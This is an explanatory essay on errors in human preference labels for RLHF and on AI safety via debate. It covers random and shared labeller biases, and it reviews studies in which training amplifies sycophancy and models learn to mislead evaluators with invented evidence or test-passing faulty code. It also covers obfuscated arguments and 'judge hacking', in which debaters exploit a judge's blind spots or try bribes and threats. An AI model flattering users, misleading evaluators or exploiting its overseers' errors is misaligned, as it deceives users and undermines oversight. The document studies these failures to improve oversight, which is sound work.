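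Real flip rates may be nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, estimated that 20 to 40 per cent of training pairs disagree with the ground truth, such as the choice an expert would make. They treated one large reward model's choices as the truth, corrupted them at different rates, and trained a smaller language model on the result. When fewer than 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, an extra ten percentage points of error lowered the trained model's win rate against the untrained one by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45 per cent of labels wrong, training still improved the model.

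*RLTHF* (2025) offers a rougher sign of error in real data. A model disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices. Reversing those labels before training raised the resulting chatbot's win rate against its starting point from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent, so the reversals apparently corrected more labels than they spoiled. On a second dataset, of summaries, the gain was less than one percentage point.

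### Shared errors

Suppose instead that nobody slips, but all labellers are drawn to confident answers. A right but hesitant answer should score one point higher than a wrong but confident one. If labellers add 1.5 points for the confident tone, the wrong answer ends up half a point ahead, and only 38 per cent of labellers choose the right one. With 100 labels, a developer could estimate that share to within about ten percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the margin shrinks to one percentage point, and the developer can be almost certain of a ranking that is wrong.

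Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of errors matters and their type does not, but they tested only errors that did not consistently favour one kind of answer. One type was equally likely on every pair, another occurred mostly on close calls, and the third came from adding random noise to each answer's score. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers flipped labels to favour shorter answers. When they flipped at least 20 per cent of the labels, a training method designed to withstand random errors did worse than the standard method.

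People rate answers higher when they sound confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, another marked their errors, and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

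Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer. Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more assured.

These crowdworkers were paying attention. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong question, and the crowdworkers rated them below the genuine answer more than 97 per cent of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor first impression seems to have affected their other judgements, as in the halo effect. The crowdworkers could tell that an answer was off topic just by reading carefully, but they would have had to look up a false statement in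 a fluent answer to notice it.

A preference for length is harder to classify, because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models' scores rise with length when the extra words are informative, and that the effect flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (word fragments). Removing the whole preference for length would therefore remove some information about quality. The same paper cites a finding that models trained to exploit a reward model's preference for length also became more flattering, and that models trained to exploit its preference for flattery also wrote longer answers, so correcting for one surface cue at a time may not be enough.

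### How training enlarges a shared error

A slight preference among labellers can become a strong one in the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined data used to train four reward models. When only one of two answers used lists or similar formatting, labellers had chosen that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

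The researchers then produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, people slightly disliked these features, with a correlation of −0.12 between having more of the feature and being preferred. For a reward model, the correlation was +0.36. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half of the time. The labellers' slight preference for jargon may have arisen because good answers happened to contain it, but the reward models rewarded the jargon itself.

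The next stage of training magnifies the error again. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens with *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In the idealised version of the training step, the probability of each answer changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of training, meaning how far it may push the chatbot away from its earlier behaviour.

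Suppose that before this step a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 20 per cent of its answers, and that every agreeing answer earns half a point more reward than every correction. With the same labeller bias in each case, agreement rises to 29 per cent when β is 1, 65 per cent when β is 4, and 97 per cent when β is 10.

More generally, when training is weak, the change in any behaviour is about β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Random errors also give some individual answers undeserved scores, and training will reinforce those answers, but the direction of the errors varies from request to request. Labellers' shared liking for agreement shifts scores in the same direction every time, so the chatbot can earn higher reward by agreeing, even on requests that no labeller has seen.

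Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers, which optimises more strongly for the reward, made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher. It made the final answer more truthful on the others, which were the majority.

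Under the Bradley–Terry model, whether the reward favours agreement or correction depends on the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over all pairings of an agreeing answer with a correction, where p is the share of labellers who prefer the agreeing answer, and not simply on how many labellers prefer each. Suppose that in nine of ten pairings, 55 per cent of labellers prefer the agreeing answer, which contributes 0.20 each time. In the tenth, the agreeing answer contains such an obvious mistake that only 5 per cent prefer it, which contributes −2.94. The average is −0.11, so the reward favours correction even though most labellers preferred the agreeing answer in nine of the ten pairings. Errors that nearly all labellers catch can therefore outweigh many that a slight majority miss.

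### Do labellers reward sycophancy?

The best-known evidence that labellers favour answers matching the user's beliefs comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted 71.3 per cent of labellers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but even the strongest features changed an answer's chance of being chosen by only about six percentage points. Labellers also tended to reward truthful answers.

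In a second experiment, the researchers gathered 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers saw a user state each one, followed by two replies. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other, sycophantic reply agreed with the user as persuasively as possible, and was the one with the highest reward out of 4,096 candidates. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Anthropic's reward model for its chatbot Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it did so 95 per cent of the time.

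These crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, which may have helped them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the request also labels the answers, because someone who shares the mistake tends to choose the answer that repeats it.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They had an AI grader assess whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them, across three sets of human labels. The grader matched the majority of human graders on 92 per cent of a test sample. The table shows how often labellers preferred the answer that agreed more with the user's claim, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

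| Source of the labels | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena: members of the public comparing chatbots | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment: labellers from five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

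In HH-RLHF, the data that Sharma and colleagues used, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own requests, has the worst figure, as the conjecture about shared mistakes would predict. But the three sources differ in many other ways, including their instructions to labellers and their mix of topics. Labellers in Community Alignment slightly preferred to see mistaken users challenged, so people do not always favour sycophancy.

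A preference for agreeing with users can do harm even when users are mostly right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general, and so reward agreement with users who are wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all five reward models it tested still favoured sycophantic answers, although the four newer ones did so much less than the oldest.

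Labelling is also only one cause of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the request increased it by an average of seven percentage points across 14 chatbots, without any new training. AI judges now do much of the routine labelling that people used to do, and they may be worse at it. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges preferred the flattering version of an answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

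### Learning to convince without being right

A chatbot that learns to exploit labellers' weaknesses might become more convincing without becoming more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 45 evaluators and 150 hours of their work.

In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators had the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, too long to read in the three minutes they were given. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

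The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. They used two reward models for the reading task, one specific to the task and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
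|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators gave the wrong verdict on 58.5 per cent of the reading questions, which is worse than chance. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were also more tangled, so evaluators relied on their own tests. Some programs passed all of these tests but failed most of the official ones.

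Wen and colleagues presented this as the outcome of ordinary training practices. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and disputed that in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could not have recognised the right answers, and training could only teach the language model to sound plausible.

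Fluri and his co-authors repeated the training with the general reward, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and no longer fell as reward increased. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain on the programming task, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the problems.

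Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real labellers often lack the time to consult long documents. On that reading, the experiment shows what happens when the reward comes from a judge who cannot check anything. It is still good evidence that the resulting arguments fool people, but it does little to show that standard training produces such arguments. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, and those models misled evaluators far less often.

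### When labellers disagree

Developers often judge the quality of labels by how often labellers agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs.

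Two people who labelled by coin toss would agree half the time, so researchers usually report *kappa*, the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most possible. Here the observed agreement of 0.714 gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.43. Kappa was higher for reports on law (0.50) and science and technology (0.48) than for reports on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35).

Agreement is lower still when labellers have more options. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. An AI judge matched the most popular label much better on turns where the people agreed.

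If all disagreement came from independent random slips, kappa would equal (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels with a slip, and the number of labels needed would be proportional to 1/kappa. The experts' kappa of 0.43 would mean slips on about 17 per cent of labels, and developers would need 2.3 times as many labels as with perfect experts. This calculation assumes that slips are independent and random, which can fail in two ways.

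Shared errors inflate agreement between labellers. If all labellers prefer the confident wrong answer, kappa is 1. A company that selects labellers for agreeing with their colleagues might make the labels worse by dismissing a labeller who correctly disagrees because they checked the facts. Majority voting removes scattered errors but leaves shared ones.

Differences in values lower agreement between labellers even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, some labellers will prefer a brisk reply to the user who is panicking about a presentation, and others will prefer a warm one. Irving and Askell's definition of a right answer suggests counting a choice as an error if the labeller would take it back after checking the facts and having their bias pointed out, and as a difference in values if they would stand by it. Labellers agree less on the arts and daily life than on law and science,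 which suggests that much of the disagreement on the first two comes from differences in values.

The estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of labels are wrong therefore needs some caution, because it counts departures from experts' choices as errors, and experts disagree with one another on 29 per cent of the pairs of research reports. Some of these errors must be differences of taste, which more careful labelling would not remove and a reward model with a single score per answer cannot represent. If 60 per cent of people prefer a brisk reply, a model trained with that reward model will learn to reply briskly to everyone.

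### What labelling requires

These studies provide little direct evidence on whether more intelligent or open-minded people give better labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability, and none of the other labelling experiments described here tested labellers' reasoning or thinking dispositions. In related work on fact-checking, *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examines whether crowdworkers' traits and cognitive biases predict how far off they are when they rate the truthfulness of statements, but that is a different task from choosing between two AI answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing labels for biases that vary with the rater's state, which a one-off test of ability would miss.

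The evidence on effort suggests that effort alone is not enough to prevent errors. The evaluators in the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 against 540 seconds) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. Error rates rose for 90 per cent of them. Their tests were too simple to expose the remaining faults.

It thus seems that labellers must pay sustained attention, check claims that could be false, and resist surface cues such as confidence, length and flattery. Paying attention mainly reduces random errors. Checking claims and resisting surface cues matter more because they reduce errors that labellers share. To check claims, labellers need the source material and time to use it, and often subject knowledge or an AI assistant.

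Cognitive ability probably helps labellers follow a difficult answer, but it may help them less to resist surface cues. Stanovich and West found that ability helps mainly when something signals that a first impression may be wrong, and a confident tone doesn't signal that. Telling labellers to verify one factual claim in each answer before choosing would provide such a signal. This instruction might improve labels more than hiring people with higher test scores, but no experiment described here has compared the two.

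Checking takes time that labellers could spend on further labels, and AISI lists this trade-off among its open questions. If errors are random, a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. Spending twice as long on each label halves the number of labels, so it is worthwhile only if (1 − 2e)² at least doubles. Labellers who err 35 per cent of the time would need to get down to 29 per cent, which seems achievable. For labellers who err 10 per cent of the time, no improvement could justify doubling the time, because even a perfect label is worth only 1.6 of theirs. Extra labels do not correct an error that all labellers share, so a check that removes it is worth the time even if it leaves far fewer labels.

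## What a debate judge has to be able to do

To be sure a long answer is right, a labeller has to check all of it. Debate is meant to reduce this to one small check, because an opposing AI searches the answer for mistakes and shows the judge the most damaging one. The judge can then be much less capable than the debaters, but the verdict may depend entirely on that check.

### The argument for debate

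The argument has three premises:

- Every argument for a false answer contains a false step.
- The opponent can find that step.
- The judge can tell that the step is false once the opponent points to it.

If all three hold, a debater who defends a false answer loses to an honest opponent. AI systems trained to win debates should then learn to give true answers, since those are the answers they can defend.

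The premise that a false answer needs a false step holds only if the steps together would establish the answer. An AI might argue that a bridge is safe because its steel is sound and its bolts are tight, and both could be true of a bridge whose foundations are washing away. The judge therefore has to consider both whether the steps are true and whether they would establish the answer. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) handle this by having everyone accept, before the debate begins, a rule for combining the steps. They assume people can easily verify that the rule works, and they allow it to reject sound arguments whose structure is too hard to verify.

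The opponent's job is to find the false step, so this premise requires little of the judge except patience. Michael and colleagues found that ending debates too early was a central cause of their judges' mistakes. Opponents can also do their job badly. Akbir Khan and colleagues report in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that most wrong verdicts in their debates occurred because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

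*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what the judge has to check. An AI submits a large change to a program, and its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing what it does with that input. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a library (a collection of ready-made code), and says the library does not behave as described. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version. The judge can settle this by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the code.

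Even this judge needs to know enough about software to find the version and see why it matters. The judge must also decide the debate based on what they find. If judges confirm that the opponent is right but still prefer the first AI's fluent explanation, training will reward fluency.

Irving and colleagues proved an idealised version of the argument. With optimal debaters, a judge who can perform only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single AI and no opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. They called this an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the judge computes without mistakes.

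### Following an argument and producing one

Debate relies on arguments being easier to check than to find. Similarly, most people would take a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the judge only has to add and subtract as the debate proceeds, then test whether a single number is prime. In a simple version, the debaters disagree about how many primes there are below a million. Bob gives the right answer, 78,498, and Alice says 78,499. Each must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. Because their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and the debate moves there. After 20 halvings they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check without counting the primes below a million or knowing how to.

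The judge of this debate must do short sums and remember that whoever is wrong about the last number loses. Following an argument in ordinary prose is harder. Irving and Askell describe a strong judge as checking that complex reasoning is consistent with itself and with facts that people can verify. In a contract dispute, that might mean noticing that a debater now relies on clause 14 but argued six speeches earlier that it did not apply. Working memory helps, but the opponent can also help by quoting the earlier speech.

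A judge cannot settle every dispute by checking a single step. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simple model in which debaters take turns revealing facts about the world. The judge can verify only one fact per debate, but this is enough to deter lying, because the opponent can point out any lie. Debaters can still mislead the judge by choosing which true facts to reveal, and they may have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall.

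The judge in this model has limited patience but is otherwise superhuman, knowing the prior probability of every possible state of the world and updating on each new fact without error. A human judge has to weigh the evidence by feel, as in the debate about the Soviet agent Pashkov, where both sides had genuine quotations. Weighing evidence is closer to producing an answer than to following an argument, so such debates require more ability from the judge than ones that end in a sum or a version number.

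### One check instead of twenty

Suppose a judge assesses any single step of an argument correctly 95 per cent of the time and makes errors at random. If the judge checks a 20-step argument alone, the chance of assessing every step correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. In a debate, the opponent points to one step, and the judge has a 95 per cent chance of assessing it correctly. To do as well alone, the judge would have to assess each step correctly about 99.7 per cent of the time.

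*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

They use a method called cross-examination. Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob named, then reads that step's result and its two inputs. Naming one of s steps takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads at most

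log₂ s + 3

bits. This comes to 23 bits for a computation of a million steps and 43 for a trillion. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, no protocol can get by with fewer than about 20. Allowing the judge to choose at random what to read would lower this minimum by at most three bits. More generally, any problem that debate can settle efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

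In principle, then, a debate judge needs neither stamina nor a large memory. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows fixed rules perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters were limited or if the verdict depended on human values. And because the judge reads so little, nothing else in the debate can correct the verdict if the judge gets the disputed step wrong.

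### When the opponent cannot find the false step

In 2020 Beth Barnes, who was working on debate with Paul Christiano, described how a dishonest debater could defeat an honest one even if the judge were perfect. The dishonest debater makes an *obfuscated argument*, which splits an easy question into hard ones, so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

In Barnes's example, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues retell it, Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows she is wrong, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows this is false for at least one range, but he has to guess which one to challenge. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range again.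 With ten ranges each time and one false claim among them, Bob's chance of guessing correctly six times in a row is one in a million.

When Bob guesses wrong, the judge checks a true claim and rightly accepts it. A more intelligent judge would do the same, so better judges cannot solve this problem. The problem also arose on its own in Barnes's experiments.

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in June 2025, frees Bob from having to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her answer into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right, and gains more the further off Bob was. The judge answers one small question at the end, and the last reward depends on how far Bob's estimate was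 from the judge's answer.

If a mistake is hidden in one of Alice's ten claims, Bob can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. His estimate is then ten percentage points too low for each of the nine true claims and 90 points too high for the false one. Alice cannot exploit the large error because she does not know which claim is false either.

However, Bob can also defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on each of many claims. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

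| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the majority decides | Errors in a quarter of the favourable studies | 4 |
| A proof has 20 steps and needs all of them | An error in any one step | 20 |
| 50 of 99 papers support a claim, and the majority decides | An error in any one of the 50 papers | 50 |

The 4 in the top row comes from the worst case, in which a random quarter of the favourable studies is always wrong. Each study is then wrong 25 per cent of the time, but the majority changes every time, which is four times as often.

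When Alice can offer only an unstable argument, she tends to lose even if her answer is true. The protocol therefore rejects some sound arguments to avoid accepting false ones. Long mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those instead. The guarantee covers only Alice's average result over many questions. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so each round can have only a few. The main theorem in the paper's first version contained an error, which three further authors found and corrected by redefining stability.

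Li and colleagues devised a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument, with a guarantee that holds for every question. Bob can win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a claim at random to pursue. If Alice falsely asserts that two-thirds of papers support her, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable don't support her, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. If three rounds of splitting are all like this, he has at least a one-in-64 chance of exposing a false claim. With 99 papers or other claims in each round, checking everything would mean assessing about 970,000 claims.

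These calculations assume that the judge is never wrong. If the judge erred at random on 5 per cent of final checks, an honest Alice would lose 5 per cent of her debates, while a dishonest Alice might lose only 6.4 per cent. Alice would still do better by being honest, but the advantage would be so small that training would need far more debates to detect it. Splitting a question into smaller pieces makes the final check easier, but it also requires the judge to make fewer errors on that check.

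Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of answers with no known structure. They conclude that theorists will have to drop this assumption to make further progress. One way is to study which questions people get wrong.

### Judge hacking

A judge might make no random errors but always misjudge a particular 2 per cent of steps, perhaps those that involve base rates. On a random sample of steps, this judge is right about 98 per cent of the time and looks better than the judge who is right 95 per cent of the time. But the chance that an argument of 100 independent steps contains at least one that this judge always gets wrong is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

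A dishonest debater needs only one step that the judge will misjudge. The debater can attack a true answer by challenging a true step that the judge will wrongly reject, or defend a false answer by placing the falsehood where the judge will accept it even after the opponent points it out. For the chance of such a step to stay below 5 per cent in arguments of this length, the judge could misjudge no more than about one step in 2,000.

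In practice, the steps of an argument are not independent. An argument about medical screening may be full of base rates, while one about a contract may contain none. This clustering reduces the share of arguments with a vulnerable step, but a debater who can choose among several arguments can pick one with such a step. Repeated splitting gives the debater more to choose from. If each claim is split into ten in each of three rounds, there are 1,000 possible final checks, and a 2 per cent blind spot would cover about 20 of them.

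*Judge hacking* means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, described the problem in a 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* Voudouris compares AI oversight to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which someone delegates work to an agent whose interests differ from their own. If a debate judge makes systematic errors, such agents can tailor their arguments to exploit those errors. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy, but they help only if the jurors do not share biases. In June 2026 Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata published a call for solutions, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*.

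Debaters can exploit a judge's weaknesses without understanding the judge's psychology. If arguments that end in a certain kind of step win more often, training will make them more common, just as labellers' shared liking for agreement makes a chatbot more sycophantic. Kovařík and Carey warned in 2019 that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribes and threats, which would work as long as the judge believed them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested rhetoric designed to exploit biases in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). When one side used it, the verdicts of 369 people shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

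*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (AISI, 2025), which outlines how debate could help show that an AI system is safe, lists systematic human error as an open problem. Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial solution in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which. Bob may therefore overrule the judge on up to that share of questions, and Alice wins only if her argument survives whichever answers he overrules. To keep Bob consistent, the protocol saves a copy of him at the start and asks the copy whether to overrule each answer. As with stability, Alice needs more evidence than would be enough if no answers were overruled.

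The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People may be wrong about only 2 per cent of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters might draw nearly all of their final questions from that 2 per cent. Readers of Irving's post also objected that researchers cannot measure how often people are wrong when nobody knows the right answers, although larger teams with more time and expertise could give a rough idea. They added that Bob might be able to overrule every answer that matters for a given debate, since those answers are a tiny share of all answers.

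A simpler defence is to stop debaters from relying on steps that the judge cannot check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge assesses solutions to mathematics problems without a search engine, so it cannot tell a real theorem from an invented one. It is instructed to mark a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. This keeps the judge from accepting solutions that rest on invented theorems, but it also leads the judge to reject some correct solutions.

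### What an intelligence test would measure

A debate judge needs to make small checks reliably, be consistent, revise a view when the evidence requires it, and have no blind spot that debaters can exploit. No study described here has tested which of these abilities intelligence tests measure, but the findings on bias and the theory of debate suggest an answer.

Small checks resemble intelligence test questions, which are short and explicit and have one right answer. Debate may also help able judges use their ability, because an opponent's objection gives them a reason to doubt their first response. However, a high test score would not help a judge check which version of a software library a program uses if the judge has never heard of software libraries.

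Intelligence tests measure only part of a judge's consistency. A judge with more working memory will probably find it easier to notice when two speeches far apart in a debate contradict each other. But a judge also needs to give the same verdict however a debater words the question, and people of higher ability are generally just as prone to framing effects as others. A test that asks each question only once, in one wording, cannot detect this kind of inconsistency.

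Intelligence tests do not measure thinking dispositions such as willingness to revise one's views. Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking come closer, although high scorers show as much myside bias as anyone else. Judges also need to be selective about when they revise, since a judge who gives way to every new argument will side with whoever speaks last. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides some evidence, as its title indicates, that ordinary people can revise their views when judging.

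Intelligence tests are least informative about blind spots. A score combines answers to many kinds of question, so always getting one kind wrong barely lowers it. Test designers also tend to drop questions that nearly everyone fails, because they do not help to rank people, but those questions would expose a blind spot shared by all judges. Even a test designed to find blind spots would have to be very long. If 2 per cent of steps fall in a judge's blind spot, a test of 60 random steps has a 30 per cent chance of including none of them. An examiner would need about 6,000 correct answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that blind spots cover less than one step in 2,000.

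Letting trained debaters find the judge's blind spots may be more practical. Irving points out that developers can always see which questions trained debaters put to the judge. Developers could give those questions to experts with plenty of time and compare the experts' answers with the judge's.

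## Experiments with human debate judges

Proofs about debate mostly assume that the judge gets the final check right. Since 2022, researchers have tested human judges by counting how often they choose the right answer. Judges have usually done better with debate than with consultancy, but there is almost no evidence on which people make better judges.

### Stories the judges had not read

To score a judge, experimenters need questions with known answers that the debaters can work out and the judge cannot. The early experiments used reading comprehension questions about a long text that the debaters had read and the judges had not.

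In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. The judges, who had 90 seconds to look at the text, were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. Short extracts that people had picked from the text did help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group let each side reply to the other, and judges again did about as well without any arguments.

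Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later with longer, more interactive debates on questions like the one about the Soviet agent Pashkov. Their judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted. Nineteen people took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Because some of the questions were flawed, the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5 per cent.

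They suspect that Parrish's judges paid little attention to the arguments because they could skim the text instead. Their own judges had only the arguments to rely on, and in nine out of every ten debates, their initial confidence was within five percentage points of 50–50.

Debate also improved calibration. When verdicts were grouped by stated confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points for debates and 17 for consultancies. Judges who were at least 95 per cent confident after a debate were still right only 88 per cent of the time. Under the scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes and extra rounds, judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Consultancy judges were right three times in four, but their average score was worse than the −1 they would have received for stopping immediately and answering 50 per cent.

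This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 argued in place of humans. Judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies. GPT-4 was less persuasive than human consultants when defending the wrong answer, fooling judges 13 per cent of the time compared with 40 per cent for humans.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got stronger debates from AI models, again on stories that the judges could not read. Human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said these judges did better with debate than with consultancy and were reasonably well calibrated. Khan's team also found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Michael warned that the consultancy trend came from an AI judge that believed the consultant about 90 per cent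 of the time, so it may not apply to people.

### Programs the judges could not understand

Judges in the story experiments did not have the text, but they could easily understand quotations from it. Researchers at New York University wanted to test judges who lacked a relevant skill. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes their two small trials with five people who had never programmed. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. The judges could question the AI models and use a search engine.

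| Trial | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier programs, argued by GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder programs, argued by Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

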